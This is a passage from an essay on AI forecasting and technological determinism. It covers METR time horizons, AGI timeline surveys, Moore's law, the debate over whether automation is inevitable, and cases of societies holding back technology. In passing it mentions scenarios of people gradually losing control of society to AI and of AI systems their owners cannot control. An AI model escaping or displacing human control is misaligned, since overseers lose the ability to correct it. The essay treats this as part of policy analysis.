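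According to Fisher and Severini, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism, arguing that their models can't support their conclusions. Snooks offers a more dynamic model instead, so he doesn't share Popper's doubts about modelling the whole of history. Perone is closer to Popper in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, a 2017 blog post. He objects only to people presenting the predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves. The charge of historicism seems fair against a law that covers everything since the Big Bang, but it has little force against an engineer who extends a graph of chip prices by five years and says what could interrupt the trend.

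### Two camps

Fisher and Severini sort the people in this debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has strong and weak members, depending on how much uncertainty they admit. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they say the change must come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he calls it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Modis, a weak skeptic, also makes long-range forecasts but reaches a different conclusion. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic because she sees little point in making such forecasts.

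They suspect that the weak transformationalists have borrowed more from the strong ones than they admit. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. That is a good reason to distrust those surveys, though later ones don't have the same flaw. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which is not far from Bostrom's "mid-century".

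Fisher and Severini think the camps really disagree about three questions that no experiment can settle. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology. The third is whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. On their account, progress stalls if bottlenecks multiply faster than the ideas that clear them, and snowballs if the ideas come faster.

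They are right that nobody can tell how history will go from knowing how a chatbot works. But they make the dispute sound less open to evidence than it is. A machine can take an accountant's job without being truly intelligent, and her employer can test whether it does the work. New evidence about bottlenecks also comes in every year. And they say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially, but slower progress would be enough if today's systems are already close.

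### What kept Moore's law going

Vinge and Kurzweil both started from the trend known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip-maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Randy Isaac of IBM called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil quotes this description but disagrees with it, because he sees the law as one case of technological evolution.

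The history mostly supports Isaac. From the 1990s, chip companies published a joint roadmap that set out what size of transistor was due in which year and what problems engineers still had to solve. A firm that made the machines for printing circuits knew its customers were planning around those dates, so it had good reason to meet them. But the roadmap could help only because physics allowed smaller transistors to be faster and cheaper for decades.

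Companies also had to spend more and more to keep the doublings on pace. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a doubling had come to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini cite the same paper's estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every thirteen years.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to last until 2019. Chip companies stopped publishing their international roadmap in 2016, and Intel released a generation of chips planned for 2016 about three years late. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia said the law was dead, and the head of Intel said it was alive. There was evidence for both views. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, which is one doubling every two years, as Moore predicted. But the H100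 has nearly seventy times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

AI companies now get much of their extra computing power by buying more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (2026) puts the rise in capital spending from the previous year at 77%. Three more years of such growth would take the four companies' spending to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of US GDP. Their spending may grow this fast for another year or two, but it can't do so for long.

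### When will AI do a month's work?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019.

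A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is about 31 times 320 minutes, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The dates below come from simple arithmetic on METR's table and are not METR's forecast.

| Doubling time | Days from November 2025 | Month-long tasks by | What has to happen to the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 440 | February 2027 | It stays as fast as it has been since 2024 |
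| 131 days | about 650 | September 2027 | It slows by about a third |
| 196 days | about 975 | July 2028 | It falls to less than half |

Every row uses the same data, so the seventeen-month gap between the earliest and latest dates comes entirely from the choice of where to start counting.

In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Reducing Claude Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% would add a third of a doubling and delay the dates by one or two months. Newer estimates of the doubling time are close to the middle of the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the doubling happens "roughly every four months", which would put the date at July 2027.

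A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard enough tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's present set, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". A month's work is ten times longer than that. Unless METR or someone else builds much longer tasks, it may be impossible to tell in February 2027 whether the forecast came true.

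All three dates also depend on several conditions that have nothing to do with the doubling time:

- Money, chips and electricity keep growing fast enough.
- Training methods keep paying off.
- A month-long task is mostly more of the same, and doesn't call for something that short tasks never test, such as living with a bad decision made three weeks earlier.
- No company or government calls a halt. OpenAI, for one, reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

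Even if all of these hold, few employers would leave a system unsupervised on month-long projects if it failed at half of them.

Forecasters can easily leave out the public's reaction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI, because they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process, as if nobody would organise against it. The paper also cites a model of self-improving machines based on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička is probably right that this assumption is unrealistic, but people's reactions could also bring the forecast dates forward, for example if frightened governments spent more on AI.

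### Forecasts and prophecies

Many forecasters would accept all this but say that it doesn't apply to them, because they give a probability and state their conditions, as Bostrom did, rather than claim that anything must happen. A probability can be tested. If someone gives a 60% probability to each of a hundred different events, about sixty should happen, and if only thirty do, that person is a bad forecaster.

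This is a good reply, but a probability that AGI will arrive by some date already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. A minister therefore can't use it as evidence that her own decision makes no difference.

The forecasts differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. *AI 2027* presented this as plausible but not certain, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said he expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo and his colleagues Lifland and Halstead, estimated that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continued, AI systems would reach month-long tasks between July and October 2027.

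The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record at prediction), got much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People could easily misread this as even odds by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert gives AGI by 2050 a chance of only about 40%. (Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, so this is rough.)

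Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while METR mostly tests software work. Even on a single forecasting site, Metaculus, the dates shown in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about how much we can infer about law, management or medicine from a trend in software. In a passage Fisher and Severini quote, Acemoglu argues that where nobody has good information about the right outcome, AI will learn mostly from what people do and so won't do better than they do. Developers can train a system on whether a program passes its tests, but a merger or a school reform may take ten years to judge. This is a serious reason to expect slower progress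 outside software and mathematics, though we can't tell from it how much slower.

### How often the sceptics were overtaken

People who doubted that the trends would continue have been wrong many times recently. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people can solve every puzzle, the best score recorded by the ARC Prize Foundation rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), says that recent results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

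AI systems have improved quickly for several years on nearly everything researchers have measured, and they may do well on a new test within months even if it looked very hard at first. Anyone planning a school curriculum or a cyber defence should probably assume that this progress will continue for another year or two, and those who expect it to stop sooner should explain what would stop it.

Enthusiasts have also made wrong predictions. I. J. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge himself mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years.

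Adams had also seen sceptics proved wrong. He pointed out in 1904 that scientists fifty years earlier had assumed the acceleration couldn't last, and that men had grown old waiting for the slowdown John Stuart Mill expected. He was right about those fifty years, but in the decade after 1900 the world's coal output grew by only about half.

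## Why do some writers hold that technology follows a fixed path?

Some writers think that because inventors make new machines out of old ones, inventions can only come in a certain order, and that once the parts for the next one exist, somebody will put them together. This would explain why the next invention has to come, which a curve of coal output or computing power does not. If they are right, people can change who invents a thing, and perhaps when, but not much else.

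### Heilbroner's grand avenue

The American economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill and asked whether societies must develop their machines in a fixed order. He thought they must. In his view, no society can reach the age of the steam-mill without passing through that of the hand-mill, or get to nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He offered three kinds of evidence:

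- Inventors working separately often come up with the same thing at about the same time. Heilbroner took this to mean that they all work along one frontier of knowledge and don't stumble on things at random.
- Technology makes no leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, or trying to get power out of the atom in 1700.
- Technology seems predictable. Heilbroner ventured that many scientists would be willing to say, in general terms, what machines will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

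He also gave two reasons why the order should be fixed. People can't build what they don't understand, or what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in ancient times, but it was an expensive toy. A useful engine needed large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Factories also depend on other factories for tools and parts, so a country needs a good deal of industry before it can take the next step.

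This explains well why steam engines came late. The evidence that technology advances without leaps and can be predicted is weaker. Heilbroner conceded that advances look gradual "particularly in retrospect", and once a machine exists, anyone can find predecessors for it. Diamond's *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) argues that leaps do occur. Predictions can also fail, as when Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that controlled fusion energy would be achieved within two decades.

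Even if inventions had to come in a fixed order, none would be inevitable, because a society can have everything an invention requires and still not develop it. Heilbroner recognised this and claimed a fixed sequence only for societies that want to develop such technology. His example was the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England. It did not become established in either country, because governments and customers showed little interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

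He also seems to have overstated how fixed the order of inventions is. He wrote that a society must master the steam-mill before it can have the hydroelectric plant, but hydroelectric plants don't use steam engines. They do need an industry that can make turbines and generators. Steam powered much of that industry in the nineteenth century, but waterwheels could probably have powered more of it.

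Heilbroner ended up a soft determinist. He thought technology feels like an outside force mainly in societies that aim at maximum output and have only "rudimentary" means of guiding it. He expected determinism to remain an open question until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967, which implies that people could one day settle the question by taking control.

### The same invention twice

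Simultaneous invention is Heilbroner's best evidence because it comes close to an experiment. If two people who have never heard of each other invent the same thing in the same year, it would probably have appeared even if one of them had never worked on it.

Sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 cases under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They found the cases in scientists' biographies and letters, according to The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly's own examples include the planet Neptune, whose existence two scientists predicted independently in 1846.

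According to Ogburn's theory, as the psychologist Floyd Allport summarized it in a 1924 review, *Social Change*, inventions are inevitable because the existing culture supplies the inventor with materials and ideas. On this view, even a genius produces only what the thought of the age was bound to produce. Kelly (2010) quotes the question "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" He suggests that if technology converges the way living things do, a replay of history would bring much the same inventions in much the same order.

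Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. This prediction is conditional, and people have a lot of control over the last condition, because governments and companies decide every year which problems they will pay investigators to work on.

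Merton also made the bolder claim that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He argued that many of these exceptions would have been multiples if the first scientist to publish hadn't caused the others to give up. That surely happens, but if discoveries made once support the theory as well as those made twice, it's hard to say what would count against it. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples doesn't show how common multiples are, because they didn't also count the discoveries that only one person made. And nobody can list the discoveries that people could have made but didn't.

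### Price's apples

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, found a way to estimate how many discoveries people miss. Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996), in *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*, call him a major pioneer of the quantitative study of science. Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each grab one at random. The apples stand for discoveries, and several men may grab the same one.

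In Price's model, 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that a particular man misses a particular apple is 999 in 1,000, so the chance that all 1,000 men miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. About 368 apples therefore stay on the tree. A similar calculation gives about 368 apples with exactly one hand on them, and the remaining 264 have two or more. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied in detail 264 real multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person, and Price compared them with his model.

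| Independent discoverers | Discoveries in the model | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is good except in the last row. Both sets of multiples add up to 264, so only their distribution across the rows counts as evidence. Real scientists read the same journals and work on the same promising problems rather than choosing at random, which may be why so many of Merton's cases have five or more discoverers.

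The model shows that multiples, in which different people independently make the same discovery, can be common even when people miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. So the example of Bell and Gray both inventing telephones doesn't show that every possible invention gets made. The model's fit with the figures doesn't prove that discovery is a matter of chance either, because other models might also fit them.

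A determinist can reasonably reply to Price that the men can return to the tree. If all 1,000 men again grab at random among all 1,000 places, about 135 of the original apples will remain after the second round, 50 after the third and 7 after the fifth. On this view, chance determines when people make a discovery, but hardly ever whether they make it. But this reply assumes that people keep searching the whole tree, and the apples on the north side will remain unpicked if nobody pays for pickers there.

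Recent measurements suggest that multiples are much rarer than Merton thought. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a study by Painter and coauthors of technical terms in evolutionary biology that first appeared in 2007 or later and that biologists kept using. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6%) came from more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is a plausible rate of independent discovery. Taken literally, that rate would mean that Price's model had only one picker for every twenty apples, and that about 95% of the apples stayed on the tree after each round.

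The 5.6% figure is probably too low. Two teams that make the same discovery will often give it different names, and one year is a short time. Teams that learn another team made the discovery first may also publish nothing. Still, if Merton were right that single discoveries are the exceptions, one would expect a much higher figure.

### How similar is the same?

Whether several people made the same invention depends on what counts as the same. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines a multiple as two or more people independently coming up with a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. Kelly lists photography as a multiple and says that Daguerre and three others came upon the same process. But Daguerre made a single image on a silvered copper plate, while Talbot made a paper negative that could be used to print many copies. Niépce, another of the four, was Daguerre's business partner, so those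 two were hardly independent.

An invention looks less inevitable, and more accidental, the more specifically we describe it. Several people invented some way of fixing an image with light, but only one or two invented the daguerreotype. Similarly, multiple discovery gives some reason to think that if one laboratory doesn't build highly capable AI, another will. It gives much less reason to think that such AI will work alone and replace workers, which is a more specific claim about its design.

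*Multiple Discovery* also stresses that scientists belong to a community and constantly exchange ideas. Hall and Héroult, whom Barnett and colleagues discuss, discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic. But they had learned similar chemistry, and both lived in countries where dynamos had made large electric currents affordable. Their case shows that the discovery didn't depend on Hall, but it can't show whether it depended on nineteenth-century science and industry, because both men had the benefit of those.

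### The stream and the tree

Barnett and colleagues use the best of this evidence in their 2025 essay for Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before they helped found the company. According to *You Better Mechanize*, many people disliked this change of plans.

People often imagine humanity as a ship's captain who can choose a destination. Barnett and colleagues compare it to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water only arrives later. Their argument for this has roughly four steps:

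1. Inventions depend on earlier ones, in what players of strategy games call a technology tree. Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. No one designed this tree, so the essay says that inventors discover it.
2. When the requirements for an invention exist, it soon follows, often in several places at once. Isolated societies also arrive at similar things, as the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields and cities laid out in grids.
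3. People can hold back a technology if it has a good substitute or would take a long time to pay off. They can't hold back one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI offers such advantages, and AI that does a whole job will beat AI that helps a person do it. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

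The essay then argues that its writers are right to hurry the automation of all work, both because somebody will do it anyway and because of the expected cures for diseases and great wealth. It ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

The first step is true, but it has the same limit as Heilbroner's sequence. In support of the second, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 soon after, in 2022. But the stethoscope appeared long after it became possible. The French doctor René Laennec made the first one in 1816 by rolling up some paper, and the Romans could have made a hollow tube too. One can reply that few doctors before 1800 were looking for disease inside the chest. If so, an invention also requires someone to want it, and the tree depends partly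 on what people care about.

The fourth step is more plausible than many critics allow. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after 1998, but programs have since become so good that the person adds little or nothing. However, chess has no customers who might prefer a human. Parents may want a human nursery teacher, and a law may require a human judge, however capable machines are. The room-cleaning example leaves out such preferences because people don't mind whether a person or a machine does the vacuuming.

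### Drago on wheels and solar panels

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, wrote one of the longest replies, *Technocalvinism* (2025). He named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will go to heaven and who to hell. He defines a technocalvinist as someone who believes that technology's course is fixed beyond human control and that nobody therefore deserves blame for speeding it up.

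Drago takes the Aztecs as evidence for his own view, that technology does not follow a fixed path. They put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although people could have pushed carts and barrows. The Incas had llamas and used them as pack animals. Drago also says that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. *No True Scotland* draws a similar lesson from a collection of premodern cases, that technology can follow more workable paths than people assume. It also discusses whether such cases still matter for modern industry.

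These cases count more against the claim that inventions quickly follow their requirements than against the claim that societies end up with whatever works best. The Incas' mountain roads had long flights of steps, where carts would have been useless, so pack llamas may have been the better solution. This kind of explanation is a problem, though, because a determinist can use it for every difference between two societies. No one can know whether the Aztecs would have come to use carts on their own, because the Spanish brought them first.

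Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim. They begin with technologies in general, but by the time they discuss nuclear power, they mean only those with overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because they can say afterwards that any technology people gave up wasn't important enough. The charge would be fair if they judged importance only afterwards, but they have said in advance that AI is one of the overwhelming technologies. Historians can therefore test the narrower claim by examining whether societies have ever given up something that valuable.

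Drago proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive, an approach known as differential technological development. His best example is solar and wind power. Governments subsidised them for decades while they couldn't compete with coal, and large-scale production then made them cheap. (Drago says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity. They produce about a third, and his figure is nearer their share of generating capacity.) He wants investors and engineers to give similar early support to AI that makes workers more productive, before AI that replaces them takes the market. He admits that he can't guarantee this would work.

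The date when cheap solar panels arrive makes a permanent difference, because people burn coal in the meantime and that can't be undone. This is true even if a determinist is right that the panels were always coming.

Drago is less convincing when he says that people who truly believe a cause is inevitable don't need to work for it. He mentions Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But Marx could have adapted Chrysippus's answer and said that the revolution would come because people like him worked for it. Barnett and colleagues can answer even more easily, because they claim only that the end is fixed and that people can hasten it. But they can't then say that their work makes no difference. If engineers who join Mechanize bring full automation forward by a year, they are responsible for the effects of its coming earlier, good or bad.

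Drago also suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable in order to recruit scarce talent. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest too, because his own company builds the kind of AI he says people should build. A commercial interest doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

### Keller's glaciers

The blogger Keller is a more awkward critic for Mechanize because Keller agrees with much of the theory. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts that how people produce things explains much about their society. Growing rice requires neighbours to share irrigation and carefully coordinate their timing, while a family can grow wheat by itself. Ploughing takes more strength than hoeing, so Keller thinks women could do more of the valuable work in hoe-farming cultures, which became less patriarchal as a result.

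Keller worries about AI because governments may treat people well partly because they need their labour, and full automation would remove that reason. Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay arguing that automation must come, and only a paragraph or two arguing that the result will be good.

Keller also objects to comparing technology's path to a stream running downhill. Water does run downhill, yet much of it is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still farm without much modern machinery, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. A society can avoid the supposedly inevitable outcome for a long time, and the people living then may care very much that it did.

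How an outcome comes about also matters, even if the outcome itself is inevitable. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

Early and perhaps accidental events may sometimes decide which of several stable technological outcomes people end up with, which economists call path dependence. A creek can work the same way. North Two Ocean Creek in Wyoming splits at the Continental Divide, with one branch flowing towards the Pacific and the other towards the Atlantic, and a fallen log at that spot could decide which ocean some of the water reaches.

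Keller doesn't want to stop AI. Delay also leads to deaths, for instance in car crashes if a union keeps self-driving cars off the roads. But Keller objects when people who speed AI up pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity", because they leave everyone else less time to prepare.

### Competition as the cause

Neither the stream nor the tree explains why the Aztecs came to have carts. The Spanish did that by conquering them, and conquest is close to the mechanism that the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015. Dafoe noticed that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult for other people's theories. He thought the idea deserved better and tried to give it a cause, which he called military-economic adaptationism. It works roughly like this:

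1. Groups such as firms, armies and states differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or more military power than others.
3. Groups that go without them lose customers, territory or independence, unless they copy the winners in time.
4. The groups that remain therefore become more alike, in ways that none of them may have wanted.

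People make real choices, but competition removes many of the groups that choose differently. Japan's rulers had little wish to industrialise before 1853, when Americans arrived with steam warships and demanded that they open their ports. Within about fifty years Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy that could defeat Russia's. The Japanese chose to make these changes, but they had seen what was happening to China and could guess that the same would happen to them if they didn't.

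The mechanism can have little effect in any one year and still have a very large effect over a century. Suppose a hundred firms of equal size share an industry, and one uses a method that lets it grow 5% a year faster than the rest. After twenty years it has less than 3% of the industry, and a historian might reasonably conclude that the method hardly mattered. After fifty years it has about 10%, after a hundred about 57%, and after a hundred and fifty about 94%.

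Dafoe's mechanism helps to settle an old dispute between determinists and constructivists. Constructivists, who include many historians and sociologists, hold that social groups shape technology through their interests and arguments. They usually study one machine over a few years, and at that scale they find plenty of choice. Determinists tend to look at whole civilisations over centuries and find very little choice. Dafoe argues that both can be right, each at their own scale. He treats his mechanism as one case of a more general theory of selection, in which tastes, laws and politics also determine which technologies survive.

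His theory therefore applies only under certain conditions. The most prominent is scale, and others follow from the mechanism. The technology must help its owner to compete. Driving on the left doesn't put a country at a competitive disadvantage, so Britain and Japan still do it. The competition must also be harsh enough to remove the losers, or at least to frighten them into copying. And selection favours whatever brings power, whether or not it is good for anyone. Even if hoe farmers were less patriarchal, as Keller thinks, that would not have protected them from a richer neighbour with ploughs.

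For AI, the argument from competition is better than the technology tree. It doesn't require every invention to follow from the last, and it is clear who would punish those who abstain. It also gives a reason to expect the outcome Barnett and colleagues predict, at least in the long run. But an AI system that its owners can't control might not give them an advantage, and if they relied on competition to show them this, they would find that out only after they had built it.

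### When the competitors are few

Selection works best with many competitors and frequent failures. A city with a thousand restaurants loses some of the bad ones every month, and after ten years the survivors will be doing much of what diners want, whether or not they have learned what that is. But there are only a few great powers, and since 1945 very few states of any size have disappeared through conquest. If only two countries can build the most advanced AI, there are too few for competition to weed out the cautious ones.

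The two governments may still rush because each fears what the other will do. But then the result comes from their beliefs and decisions, which could be mistaken or could change. Dafoe's mechanism predicts little about a single decision by two governments over five years. Predicting that decision requires a theory of how rivals respond to each other, which race models try to provide.

Competitors can also change which choices put them at a disadvantage. In 1833 the British Parliament passed the Factory Act, which banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. An owner who gave up child labour alone might have lost business to a nearby mill, but the law covered both. Owners still worried about foreign competitors, yet Britain's cotton industry kept growing. An agreement between states could do something similar for AI, if each could check that the others were complying. There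 is no world parliament to enforce such an agreement, so it would be harder to maintain than the Factory Act.

Agreements not to build AGI are likely to be weakest when they leave out countries or companies that could gain by building it. An agreement therefore has to include everyone who could catch up while it lasts, and that number grows as computing power gets cheaper. Agreements are also less likely to survive the longer they need to last. One with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has about a 74% chance of lasting ten years, but only about a 22% chance of lasting fifty. These odds are much more discouraging for someone who wants AGI never to exist than for someone who wants ten more years to prepare for it.

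## Have societies ever turned away from a technology within reach?

Barnett and colleagues claim that people cannot hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Testing this claim means looking for societies that could have had such a technology but turned it down. How much people can shape the technologies they accept also matters, because a society that can't choose between designs for something as simple as a bicycle is unlikely to be able to refuse superintelligence.

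### Why the same technology can turn out differently

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker use the bicycle, now a famous example, to argue that social groups help decide what form a machine takes. Around 1880 the standard bicycle was the penny-farthing, with a front wheel up to five feet across. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous, and women in long skirts and older men mostly avoided it for the same reason. Because one group saw the machine as exciting and the other saw it as unsafe, they wanted engineers to solve different problems.

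John Boyd Dunlop patented his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until people who used it began to win races. Racers then adopted it for speed, while other riders wanted it for comfort, and the argument over bicycle design died down. By the late 1890s nearly all cyclists rode a "safety" bicycle with two equal wheels, a chain and air tyres.

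A determinist can reply, probably rightly, that the safety bicycle would have won whatever anybody thought of the penny-farthing, because its chain let a small wheel go as fast as a big one. The recumbent, a later case, is better evidence for Pinch and Bijker's view. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the record for distance ridden in an hour while lying back on a recumbent, and in 1934 the sport's governing body barred recumbents from ordinary racing. Nearly everyone still rides upright, and nobody knows how many would if recumbents had been allowed.

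The historian Thomas Hughes thought that people can shape a young technology fairly easily but find an old one much harder to redirect. As a system grows, people invest money in it, train for it and build careers on it, and he called the result "momentum". One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. Before and during the First World War, it learned to make ammonia at very high pressure and built huge works to supply the makers of explosives. After the war it had too little work for its engineers and equipment, so it turned to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported petrol, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the group BASF had joined, accepted a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government. Hughes thought momentum could be broken, but only by something like the oil embargo of 1973.

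AI has quickly gained a lot of momentum. But AI chips go out of date in about five years, whereas a dam can work for a century, so companies have to keep deciding to buy more chips.

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the mathematics of path dependence in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A simple version uses an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

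If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red and one blue, so the next draw is more likely to be red as well. After two draws there are four balls, and the chances work out as follows:

- Three red and one blue: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- Two of each: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.
- One red and three blue: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The pattern continues for any number of draws. Any particular order of *n* draws that includes *k* reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing *k* reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever *k* is. After 1,000 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 1,000 is therefore equally likely. By then, one more ball changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles down in every run, and the value it settles on is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

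Early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending with the majority. But if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, about 95% of runs end with between 43% and 57% red, and no single draw makes much difference. This is a bit like Hughes's momentum, since a push that would have decided the outcome at the start has almost no effect later.

Real technologies can have more extreme outcomes than the urn. In Arthur's main model, a technology gets better as more people use it. Once one is far enough ahead, even people who would have preferred its rival choose it, and it takes the whole market. Arthur suggested that this had happened with nuclear reactors, because the US Navy chose a water-cooled design for its submarines in the 1950s and power companies then built on that experience. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that many claims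 of a worse technology winning by accident are wrong, and they are probably right in some cases.

AI may have had an accident of this kind. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early money and hardware went to programs that followed hand-written rules. But neural networks eventually became the dominant approach. The urn also keeps filling whichever colour leads, so path dependence suggests that AI could have taken another form but gives little reason to think that people could have done without it.

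### Collecting refusals

Maas therefore looks for cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or use a technology, or to delay one, that is feasible and that someone wants. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, but says that many still need much more analysis. The candidates include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up.

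One of his cases is about AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The decision probably had more to do with disappointing results than with caution.

Some of the other proposed examples look weak. Maas says that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. But electric cars were also harder to tour in, because their batteries were heavy, slow to charge and soon empty. Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians now tend to think the shoguns tightly controlled guns rather than banning them.

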